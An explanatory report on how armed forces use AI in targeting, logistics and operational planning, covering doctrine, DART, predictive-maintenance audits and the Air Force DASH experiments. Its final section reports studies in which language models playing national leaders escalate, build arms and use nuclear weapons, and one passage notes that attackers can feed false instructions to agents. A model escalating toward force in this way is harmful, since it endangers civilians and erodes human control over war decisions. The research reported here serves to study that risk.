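# How armed forces use AI in logistics, planning and targeting, and how tasks pass from people to machines

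## What a targeting chain is and how a task passes from people to software

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in staff work and in combat. Software forecasts how much ammunition a unit will need, drafts plans for a commander to compare, picks out vehicles in drone video, proposes which gun should fire at which target, and steers some weapons over the last stretch of their flight. People used to do all of this work and still do much of it. It passes to software piece by piece, often without anyone deciding that it should. It is therefore usually more useful to ask who used to do a particular task, what does it now, and what that person does instead than to ask whether "AI" or "a human" runs an operation.

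Targeting suits that kind of accounting because military doctrine, the official guidance on how forces fight, already divides it into steps. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual for operations involving several services, defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. A target is an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might act against. The targeting chain, or "kill chain" in military speech, is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Its six steps in US doctrine are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

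### The six steps

To *find* is to detect something that might be a target. Intelligence staff decide beforehand where to point the sensors and what they expect to see there, and then analysts, drone crews and forward observers watch. They discard anything that is clearly not a target or enter it on a no-strike list, and they keep looking if they can't tell what something is.

To *fix* a target, armed forces point more sensors at it, work out its position precisely enough for a weapon, establish what it is, and estimate how long it will remain open to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff place positive identification in this step. It relies on signs such as the object's appearance, its electronic emissions or its reply to a friend-or-foe signal. If a crew mistakes a civilian lorry for a troop carrier here, the strike can hit the lorry even if every later step is carried out correctly.

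*Tracking* means keeping the sensors on the object while it moves. When a crew loses the object, they have to fix its position again and perhaps find it again.

Most of the choosing happens in the step called *target*. Operations officers work out which aircraft or guns are free. Specialists called weaponeers calculate which munition would have the desired effect. Staff clear friendly forces from the area, assess the risks and check the restrictions, while a legal adviser interprets the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set when and how troops may use force). The commander or a delegated officer then makes the decision. In *engage*, the order goes out and a crew fires. In *assess*, analysts examine the effect, report it, and recommend another strike if the first one failed.

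The Joint Chiefs of Staff observe that the find, fix, track and assess steps rely heavily on surveillance and intelligence, while target and engage require more labour, forces and decisions. The steps can also overlap. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the example of an armed drone whose crew detects a target with the same aircraft that can attack it. Find and fix then happen almost together, and the strike may follow without a long approval process.

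Writers on military AI also use a different list. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes US Army exercises in which soldiers identify potential targets, locate them, filter out any that are not lawful, prioritise the rest, assign them to firing units and fire. Identify and locate roughly correspond to the doctrinal steps find and fix. Filter, prioritise and assign all fall within the step called target, and fire corresponds to engage. The CSET list has no separate steps for track and assess. It is useful because it separates three judgements that doctrine combines under "target": whether forces may strike something, whether they should strike it before other things, and what they should strike it with. Software can make one of these judgements without making the others.

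### Planned targets and targets that appear

In *deliberate* targeting, a staff knows about the target early enough to schedule an attack or keep forces on call for one. *Dynamic* targeting deals with targets found too late to include in the plan, and with known targets that planners had not selected for the current cycle. The U.S. Air Force treats the two as differing only in timing, and warns against equating deliberate with fixed targets and dynamic with moving ones. For example, planners can schedule an attack on a moving column of trucks, and a building can become a dynamic target because a general has just entered it.

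Planned targets also go through the six steps, mostly to confirm earlier decisions. Once the commander approves the day's planned air missions, authority to engage normally passes to the crews who fly them.

Deliberate air strikes take much longer to plan than dynamic ones. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, put the planning cycle for deliberate strikes at 72 hours, which means three or four days pass between a headquarters' guidance and the strike. One of them saw this delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For a dynamic strike, a staff may have only minutes to complete the whole chain, and the U.S. Air Force advises doing the steps simultaneously where possible. Commanders hold back only a few aircraft for dynamic strikes, which limits their use.

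When software proposes targets and people check them, how thoroughly they can check depends on how much time they have. An analyst with three days can question a proposed target, ask for another satellite pass and wait for the picture. If the target is a launcher that may drive off in ten minutes, the analyst has only the information already on the screen.

### Which part of the work, and how much of it

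The definition of automation in the US FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the aviation regulator, is a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. That is clear enough, but it knows only two states, before and after. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a finer scheme, which engineers still use. They split any piece of work into four functions:

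- acquiring information
- analysing it
- selecting a decision or an action
- carrying the action out

Designers can automate each function separately, to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic. At the lowest level, a person does everything. As the level rises, the machine first lists the options, then narrows them, then suggests one. Above that, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, or unless the person objects within a set time, and at the highest level it acts alone.

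The six steps fit the four functions loosely. Find and track are mostly acquisition, fix and assess are largely analysis, target is selection, and engage is carrying out the chosen action. A headquarters might be near the top of the scale for acquisition and at the bottom for selection, so calling it "automated" or "not automated" would tell a reader very little.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They wanted designers to judge a system first by how it affects the mental workload of the people who remain and their grasp of the situation, and by whether it makes them complacent or erodes their skills. An analyst who used to search video and now reviews a list of detections has a different job and can make different mistakes.

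### Three ways a task changes hands

Sometimes software takes over a task entirely. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe an example in Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for AI-assisted targeting. Once a person has approved a strike, the software sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery unit, so people no longer retype coordinates from one system into another. Retyping was slow and prone to errors, and it required little judgement, so automating it removed little human judgement from the process.

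In other cases the person stays but moves from doing the work to checking it. Software marks images that may show a vehicle, and an analyst reviews the marks. The analyst can have the time and authority to reject the software's mistakes, but sees only what the software marked. In *What is the kill chain*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says its own recognition software identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time. If that figure is right, an analyst who looks only at the alerts will miss the other 30%.

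The third change is that the check itself can become less thorough. A command may assign fewer people to it, allow them less time, or have them review only exceptions. In the last case, the software passes routine cases through and shows a person only the ones it scores as doubtful, so its scoring determines which cases anyone looks at.

Probasco reports that a US Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people, working with Maven in exercises, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hope to reach a thousand targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people shared those equally, and each decision needed only one person, they would have 72 seconds for each decision, with little time to spare. This does not prove that checking has become worse, because the comparison does not separate the 2003 staff who examined targets from those who moved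 data between systems, and most of the staff may have been moving data.

A commander can reduce the human review in a targeting chain without any new software, for example by reassigning two of three reviewers, and may think of this as a staffing matter.

### One vehicle, by hand and with software

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a rocket launcher parked at the edge of a wood. The launcher was not a planned target, so this is dynamic targeting. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, when people did this work by hand, it could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer to get from detecting a target to firing the first shot, which is enough time for a launcher to leave. The software column below combines functions that the ministry and the two CSET papers describe, and no single army necessarily uses all of them.

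| Step | People do each step | With current software | What is left for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | An analyst watches the video and spots the launcher | Software scans the video and marks the launcher | Look at the marked frame |
| Fix | The analyst identifies the type, works out the position and compares other reports | Software proposes a type and combines sensor reports into one position | Confirm type and position |
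| Track | The drone operator keeps the camera on it | Software follows it through the video | Step in when the software loses it |
| Target | Officers call round for a free battery, choose a munition and check restrictions; the commander decides | Software ranks the target, suggests a battery and routes the request | Check the restrictions, take legal advice, approve or refuse |
| Engage | A radio operator passes on the order; the crew fires | Software sends the order after approval | Fire |
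| Assess | An analyst compares images from before and after | Software collects new images and stores the assessment | Judge the damage |

Software has taken over some tasks within the steps, although a person still appears in each row. The radio operator no longer helps pass the order, and the analyst no longer searches through the video. The ministry's view that AI mainly shortens every step and replaces none is therefore fair for whole steps but understates the change within them.

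The commander's approval looks the same in the table with or without software, but the request the commander receives may differ a good deal. When people do every step, it comes from officers and analysts who have studied the launcher themselves and can answer questions about it. With software, it may arrive as a completed form, and the person who confirmed the identification may have spent a few seconds on one frame. The table cannot show whether that has happened, because it depends on staffing and time, which vary between headquarters even when the software is the same.

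### What "in the loop" leaves out

Public debate mostly reduces the division of tasks between people and software to whether a human is *in*, *on* or *out of* the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds without approval, but a person can stop it. With humans out of the loop, people have no part once the process has begun. Ukraine's defence ministry describes its approach as human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person makes the final decision to engage.

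The US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, wants the Pentagon to stop judging AI in these terms, partly because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it includes only regulating speed and distance. Similarly, in the launcher example, the commander is in the loop if the process is the whole strike, but if it is only the search of the video, the software works alone until it has something to show.

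DiNapoli's other, more serious objection is that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum for what the person contributes. He cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who listed nine roles such a person might play, including correcting errors, taking the blame and keeping a job in existence. He points to the US Army's C-RAM, a gun system that detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. An operator authorises the engagement by pressing a button, in a window that a former operator described as close to the limit of human reaction. Analysts disagree about whether such an operator is in the loop or out of it.

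Dropping the phrase "in the loop" altogether seems to go too far, because it separates weapons by what happens if nobody does anything. A weapon with a person in the loop does not fire, while one with a person on or out of the loop does. But a person can still count as in the loop after the machine has taken over the search, the analysts have moved to checking, and their commander has cut the time for checking to seconds.

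A decision-support system informs or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six things such a system does: it takes in many kinds of data, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays and reports, automates steps that follow a decision, shares a common picture, and exchanges data directly with other military systems. By contrast, an autonomous weapon, as defined in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, but it does not cover software that is not part of a weapon.

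Much of the software used in targeting falls outside the directive. DiNapoli describes three systems that the US Army tested at an exercise in 2020. TITAN gathered and enriched sensor data, Prometheus recognised threats in the data and produced coordinates, and FIRESTORM paired the coordinates with weapons. Together they covered most of the work from find to target. Michael Meier, an Army adviser on the law of war, pointed out that none of the three is a weapon system, so the directive does not apply to them. If an officer approved FIRESTORM's pairing and a crew fired an ordinary shell at the launcher by the wood, the strike would not involve an autonomous weapon.

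## How software plans supply, transport and repair

The US military was using AI for logistics a quarter of a century before it began Project Maven. The best-known early case is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which planners used during the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War. Hedberg (2002) traces the idea to Ted Kral, a programme manager at the contractor BBN, who wanted software to help people plan how to move troops and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already paying for a planning testbed, and its contractors turned the testbed into a working tool in the autumn of 1990.

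### What DART scheduled

A large deployment plan is built on a table of everything that has to move. *Using Spoken Language to Facilitate Military Transportation Planning*, by Bates, Ellard and colleagues, describes a development copy with about 20,000 cargo records and 9,000 unit records. A unit could be one person or more than a battalion. Each journey went from the home base to a port or airfield, then to a second port near the operation, and then to the final destination. The record gave the day the load would be ready, the earliest and latest days it should reach the second port, and the day the commander needed it.

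DART combined this table with a list of available ships and aircraft and simulated the deployment. A planner looked at what would arrive late, changed a port or added a ship, and ran the simulation again. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020) describes DART as a way to test whether plans written by people were feasible. In targeting, software usually makes the proposals and people check them.

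The older systems were so slow that such testing was almost pointless. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992) report in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* that planners often waited days between running a simulation and changing the plan, and that building or altering the movement table often took longer than the crisis lasted. They put the wait with DART at minutes. Bates and colleagues report that routine plan analysis fell from three days to one, while Fikes and Garvey say feasibility estimates went from four days to hours. These figures probably describe different parts of the job, and all of them trace back to the companies that built DART or the agency that paid for it.

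The most famous claim came from DARPA's director, Victor Reis, who, Hedberg reports, said that DART had repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months. It is also the hardest to assess, because verifying it would require knowing what the same deployment would have cost without DART. Reis was also defending his own agency's budget.

### Transport planning as constrained optimisation

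DART simulated a plan that someone gave it. Software can also search for a plan using constrained optimisation, which looks for the plan that minimises a chosen quantity while respecting certain limits. That quantity might be fuel, the number of flights or the day on which the last unit arrives. A common choice is weighted lateness. If load *i* arrives on day *aᵢ*, is due on day *dᵢ* and has priority *wᵢ*, the software minimises the sum of *wᵢ* × max(0, *aᵢ* − *dᵢ*) over all loads. The limits are mostly physical. A ship has a maximum load, can be in only one place at a time and cannot sail with cargo that is not ready, and a port can unload only so much in a day.

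Suppose a ship takes ten days to cross and ten to return, and can carry only one of two loads per trip. The vehicles are ready on day 0, due on day 10, and have priority 1. The ammunition is ready on day 2, due on day 12, and has priority 3. Each load's penalty is the number of days it is late multiplied by its priority. If the ship takes the vehicles at once, they arrive on time, but the ammunition arrives on day 30, 18 days late, for a penalty of 54. If the ship waits two days and takes the ammunition first, the ammunition arrives on time and the vehicles arrive on day 32, 22 days late, for a penalty of 22. The second plan is better, even though the ship sits idle for two days while the vehicles are ready to load. A planner can work this out for two loads, but 20 loads can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways, so software uses shortcuts that find good plans without trying every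 order.

Often no plan meets every demand. Fikes and Garvey describe the Barrel Allocator, a scheduler from Carnegie Mellon University that the US Air Force used to assign aircraft and crews to airlift missions. Requests typically exceeded the aircraft available. A human planner, who might know that a certain delivery could wait a day, decided which limits to relax and had the software search again.

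The best route for a convoy depends on the chance of delays and on how an enemy responds. Suppose a convoy can take a short road in 4 hours or a long road in 7, and a blocked road adds 20 hours. If floods block the short road one day in ten and never block the long one, the short road takes 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6 hours on average, so it is still the better choice. But an enemy who notices that every convoy takes the short road will block it, and the trip will then take 24 hours. If the enemy can block one road each day, planners do best to choose between the roads at random with equal odds. The trip then averages 15.5 hours whichever road the enemy blocks. Software that learns only from past travel times will keep sending convoys down the short road until enough of them have been blocked to raise the average.

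### Predicting when a part will fail

Planning repairs also involves forecasting. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), distinguishes three approaches to maintenance. Under reactive maintenance, mechanics replace a tyre when it bursts. Under preventive maintenance, they replace it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Under predictive maintenance, they use sensor readings and past records to estimate when it will need replacing. Predictive maintenance does not always require AI, though much of the current software for it uses machine learning.

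The sensors on a gearbox might record vibration and temperature. The software compares recent readings with those from earlier gearboxes, some of which failed, and estimates the probability that this one will fail within a set period, such as the next 50 flying hours. The rule is to replace the part if the probability of failure times the loss from a failure exceeds the loss from replacement. If the probability is 0.08 and a failure would mean 100 hours of lost use, the expected loss is 0.08 × 100 = 8 hours. Replacement takes 6 hours, so the mechanics should replace the part.

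Across 100 such aircraft, replacing every gearbox takes 600 hours, while waiting leads to about eight failures and takes 800 hours. The rule saves 200 hours, but about 92 of the 100 gearboxes that mechanics replace would have lasted the period, so a correct forecast will usually look to them like a false alarm.

The decision also depends heavily on its inputs. The break-even probability here is 6%, so if the software estimates 8% when the true figure is 4%, the mechanics do unnecessary work. If a failure could kill the crew, even a very small probability justifies replacement. The 6-hour figure applies only if a new gearbox is in stock. If it takes three days to arrive, grounding the aircraft at once would keep it out of service for 78 hours, and it may be better to order the part and keep flying until it comes. That works only if the supply system accepts an order for a replacement before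 the old part fails.

### What the audits found

The Pentagon first told the services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that they had tried it on many aircraft, ships and vehicles but had not fully adopted it on any. The services did not regularly replace parts based on its forecasts.

The services did report successes. The Army credited predictive maintenance with preventing four serious aircraft accidents, and said sensors on an Apache helicopter had detected a gearbox fault that might have caused a failure within hours. It also reported avoiding $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years. The Navy said incidents in which aircrew suffered from a lack of oxygen or loss of cabin pressure fell by about 80% after it introduced a forecasting tool in 2019.

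The services produced these figures themselves, from limited trials, and Army aviation officials told GAO that they lacked the data to show cause and effect. This is hard to show partly because nobody can observe whether a part removed early would have failed. Analysts could inspect the removed parts for damage, or compare similar units with and without the software, but they would need to know which parts mechanics removed because of a forecast. In 2022 the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal auditor, recommended a standard way of identifying those parts.

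GAO made 16 recommendations and by January 2026 had closed nine as implemented. Each service now has an office in charge of predictive maintenance. Six of the seven open recommendations concern measuring results. The Navy has set metrics and a procedure for reporting them every year, but GAO has not confirmed either step for the Army, the Air Force or the Marine Corps. The Army expects that its metrics may come in 2027.

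Predictive maintenance has spread. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in August that it was among the most popular uses of AI with Air Force acquisition executives and that some programmes already used it. One of those executives told Janes that his tools were typically for commercial-type engines (McDonald, 2026, *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts*). For these engines, the Air Force benefits from tools that the commercial sector already uses.

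GAO's *Air Force Readiness* (2026) reports that delays at the Air Force's three main repair depots have increased considerably since 2019. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unplanned Depot Repairs on the Rise, but USAF Metric Undercounts Delays* adds that officials often moved the target date after finding unplanned work, which hid part of the delay. The GAO report was not an audit of predictive maintenance, and ageing aircraft could account for the trend, but any savings from forecasting have not been enough to reverse it.

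### Where the forecasts fail

Many failures begin with missing data. Army officials responsible for ground vehicles and for aircraft maintenance told GAO that they had too few portable computers to copy readings from the machines. Navy ships have limited bandwidth for sending data ashore, and the Navy now takes some readings once a second instead of once an hour. Other data belongs to manufacturers, and Shephard Media's *GAO highlights the need for more commercial data and availability improvements* reports that the Pentagon had failed to write access to their detailed equipment data into its contracts.

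Bad forecasts also affect how people treat later ones. When the Navy first tried predictive maintenance aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. In a second trial on the same ship, with corrected algorithms and some coaching, the crew acted on the prompts more often. Their initial distrust was reasonable, but if it had outlasted the errors, it would have become algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

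A correct model can still fail when conditions change. The KC-46A tanker is based on Boeing's 767 airliner, but Air Force and supply officials told GAO that its parts failed more often than expected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Tanker Fleet Struggling with Readiness*. Those failures happened in peacetime, whereas in war crews fly more hours from worse airfields, and enemy fire destroys parts that would never have worn out.

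The risk of wartime shortages from peacetime forecasts is greatest when planners have used those forecasts to cut stocks. Suppose a base needs four pumps in an average peacetime month, and failures occur independently. A stock of eight will last the month about 98% of the time, so planners may see a ninth as unnecessary. If war triples the average to 12, eight pumps will last the month only about 16% of the time, even though the forecast was accurate for peacetime.

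Spare parts were already scarce before predictive maintenance added to demand. Air Force officials told GAO that they had no additional parts to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker, and that shortages also limited it on the B-1 bomber. Forecasting can make a shortage worse at first, because units ask for a new part while the old one is still in the aircraft, so the depot does not yet have the old one to overhaul.

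### How the jobs change

DART gave planners control of the analysis. Berliner and colleagues expected the work to move from the computer centre to the planner's desk, where the main limit would be the planner's ability to use the tools. They predicted that training would focus less on operating the software and more on planning. With schedulers such as the Barrel Allocator, the planner's job changed further, from writing the schedule to setting its limits and judging the result.

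With predictive maintenance, mechanics do less work on a fixed schedule and more in response to prompts from software. An Army unit in Hawaii saved 6,100 maintenance hours in a year by adjusting when it did jobs such as oil changes. Officials told GAO that such savings might eventually allow the services to employ fewer mechanics, although temporary exemptions let units use the saved hours on repair backlogs. In the short term the workload may grow, because experienced mechanics have to learn the system and teach it to others. The number of uniformed maintenance staff in the four services fell by about 29,000 between 2007 and 2021, but predictive maintenance was not used widely enough in those years to explain much of the decline.

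Supply clerks have traditionally processed requests after something broke. As the services begin to let units order parts before they need them, clerks will have to decide whether a forecast justifies giving one unit a scarce part when another already has an aircraft grounded for lack of it.

### Why these tasks meet less objection, and how they reach targeting

The resistance that GAO recorded came from mechanics who doubted the predictions or had no time for extra work. Objections to targeting software are different because it helps decide whom to attack. A wrong supply forecast usually wastes money or time, and someone can often correct it with another delivery. Hauliers, railways and airlines use similar tools, so the military can point to a civilian record. But the stakes in logistics are lower only on average, since a missed gearbox fault can kill a crew and a unit without ammunition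 may lose a battle.

Logistics software also shapes combat decisions before anyone proposes a strike. In the shipping example, the ammunition went first because someone had given it a priority of 3, and that number determines which units can fire the following week. Planners used DART to judge whether forces could reach a theatre in time for a given course of action, one of the candidate plans a staff prepares for its commander. A plan that failed this test was unlikely to advance.

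The link becomes more direct when the same platform holds supply and targeting data. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System* says the US Army is exploring the use of Maven, which it built for targeting, to track supply chains and compare scenarios. The Alliance promotes missile defence, and its short profile gives no case of supply data ruling out a strike, but this could easily happen. Software that matches weapons to targets needs data on which batteries have suitable ammunition and working guns. A crew wrongly recorded as having shells will discover the error when the order arrives, but if the record wrongly shows that a battery has none, the software leaves it off the list, and the officer choosing from that list may never learn that the battery could have fired.

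## How software drafts and compares plans of operation

Commanders seldom write their own plans. Their staff drafts a few courses of action for them to choose from, and software now drafts some of these. If both the staff and the software leave out a workable plan, the commander may never consider it.

### From a mission to a decision

In the US Army's version of the process, a headquarters receives a mission, such as seizing a river crossing by Friday. The staff begin with mission analysis, in which they read the order and its annexes, study the ground and the enemy, and count the forces available. They then draft several courses of action. Each has to be feasible, worth the likely losses, and different enough from the others to be a real alternative. Next they war-game each plan, with an officer playing the enemy and answering every move. They compare the remaining plans and recommend one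 to the commander, who picks a plan, changes it or sends the staff back to work.

Staffs often compare plans with a table of weighted scores. For example, a direct assault on the crossing might score 5 for speed and 2 for avoiding losses, while a detour scores 2 and 4. With equal weights, the assault wins 7 to 6. If avoiding losses counts double, the detour wins 10 to 9. Whoever sets the weights can therefore determine which plan is recommended.

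Software can now help with every step up to the commander's decision. It summarises documents, drafts plans, simulates them and ranks them. Air Force officials want software to do a staff officer's drafting and people to give the orders, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

### How a program produces a plan

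The quickest method is to ask a large language model. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early example built at the US Army's research laboratory. A user entered the mission as text, with a map image if needed, and the program added military doctrine to the request. The model returned a plan within seconds, and the user could ask for changes in ordinary language. In tests on a militarised version of the computer game StarCraft II, the plans compared well with the results of reinforcement learning, a method that improves by trial and error over many games. But the game is much simpler than a battle. A language model also produces text that plausibly follows from its input, so its plan could still send out an aircraft without enough fuel to return.

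Search software works like the optimisation in transport planning and rejects any plan that breaks a limit such as fuel. A simulator then runs a plan many times with chance events, and the share of successful runs is an estimate of the plan's probability of success. If an aircraft must pass three air-defence sites and the simulator gives each a 20% chance of shooting it down, the aircraft survives in 0.8³, or about 51%, of runs. Ten thousand runs will give a figure close to this even if the true chance at each site is 40%, in which case the aircraft would survive only about 22% of the time. Adding more runs can't reveal the error because they all use the same 20% figure.

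AI agents can combine the two methods, because they are language models that call other software. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for Brazil's armed forces. A coordinating agent would split a request into parts and hand them to specialised agents, each with access to only some data and tools. To plan a resupply route, an agent would check maps, weather forecasts and reports of dangerous areas, then present alternative routes with its evidence. A person would have to approve anything that affects weapons. The design is only a proposal so far. Braga and colleagues warn that agents do worse on long tasks, where errors build up, and that attackers can feed false instructions to agents that exchange messages.

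### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most detailed public results for military planning software come from the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), three experiments that the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025. Companies and a team of Air Force programmers had up to two weeks to write tools. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, then worked through simulated combat with and without the tools.

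| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions against an object are possible, permitted and desirable | Choose weapons for an identified target | Draft full courses of action |
| Software teams | 4 companies, 1 Air Force team | 6 companies, 1 Air Force team | 6 companies, 1 Air Force team |
| People without the tools | Air Force gave only a ratio | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
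| With the tools | A seventh of the time | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Number of options | 3 times as many valid ones | 30 times as many | Several per problem, no total given |
| Quality | Errors on par with people's | Errors on par with people's; about 70% valid for one tool | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |

The DASH 1 figures come from an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). American and Canadian battle managers first completed a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Because the run with the new software always came second, practice may explain part of the improvement.

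Major General Robert Claude's figures for DASH 2, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), work out at 400 times as many options per second from the software as from people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. The speedup in DASH 1 was sevenfold, but it was based on the average decision time of people and software together. That measure is closer to what a headquarters would gain, because a plan is of little use until someone has checked it.

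Claude also said that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official account by Henley, seems to conflict with this, since it puts the software's accuracy on par with people's. Both can be true if the people made many mistakes too. The kind of mistake also matters, because a reviewer will notice a tank on an air mission but may need specialist knowledge to notice the wrong sensor.

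DASH 3 produced the most favourable result. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were workable 97% of the time, against 48% for plans by American, Canadian and British personnel. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. He also acknowledged the limits of the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under time pressure and given them tasks outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people tended to forget under stress. The company behind the best tool had reworked all of it into a form its software could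 use.

The 97% figure also comes from the best of seven tools, and the Air Force did not publish results for the others. A fairer test would compare that tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced closures and delays by hand. The tools therefore had little chance to repeat the kind of error Claude described after DASH 2.

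The Air Force judged the plans itself and did not state in its accounts who the judges were or whether they knew which plans came from software. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The results are good evidence that software can draft options quickly when people are overloaded and the data is in order, but much weaker evidence about experienced planners doing familiar work.

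DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* describes how the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in one workflow in May 2026. One identified objects, the next matched forces to them, and the last drafted courses of action. An air battle manager said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take, although the Air Force was still analysing the data. Linking tools compounds their mistakes. If each of the three is right 90% of the time and they fail independently, all three are right only about 73% of the time.

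### Thunderforge and the tools of 2026

Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is for campaigns across a whole theatre, whereas DASH dealt with problems that last minutes or hours. Defense One (2025) reported that the unit awarded the contract in March 2025 to Scale AI, a software company, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The customers, the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, want help developing campaigns and allocating forces.

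The Indo-Pacific command tried some of the functions in a tabletop exercise that June. According to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which quotes IEEE Spectrum, several agents criticise a plan from the standpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that the planners missed. Agents used this way don't have to write the plan themselves. Other functions came later or were still to come. In January 2026, Tadross and Jonker wrote in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, on Scale AI's website, that agents "will be designed" to test plans in thousands of simulations overnight.

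By October, *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, described Thunderforge as in use across both commands. It cited independent testing in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The digest does not name the organisation that ran the test, and the item promotes a Scale AI eBook. The same figure headlines a sponsored advertisement by the company, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. A gain of that size is plausible, and control groups are the right method, but outsiders cannot assess the result without knowing how many teams took part and who judged their output. Scale AI concedes that experiments with AI in wargaming have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide adoption.

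Some comparisons are hard to interpret even when their design is public. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes one in which 14 students did mission analysis by standard methods while two others built AI agents for the same job. If the pair finished first, the reason might be the software, the pair's skill, or the time a group of 14 needs to agree.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for generative AI, reached 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 the previous December. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* lists military planning among the platform's uses, alongside routine office work. The Pentagon also announced Agent Network that June. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the results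 into structured options for commanders within seconds. People keep the authority over targeting decisions, and the Pentagon promised rigorous testing. A staff normally waits for a mission before it starts planning, but Agent Network will start on its own if it works as described.

### Language models in simulated crises

Because a feasible plan can still make a war worse, researchers have had language models play national leaders in simulated crises to see how readily the models choose force.

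In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models control eight fictional nations over 14 turns. Each turn, the models chose every nation's actions from a list that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in some games, often in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The least restrained model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been further trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. The models tested are now several generations old.

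In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Jensen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for advice on 400 written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A headquarters that switches models may therefore get different advice on the same question.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports on 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders, choosing actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with an announced final turn.

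Because the 95% depends on the game's rules, it is hard to apply to a real crisis. A player who knows that the game ends on the next turn has little reason to hold back. The researcher also chose the actions on the ladder and the wording of the instructions, and no real people die. A rate of escalation also can't show that models are more warlike than people unless people play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but could be more aggressive and shifted with details of the scenario.

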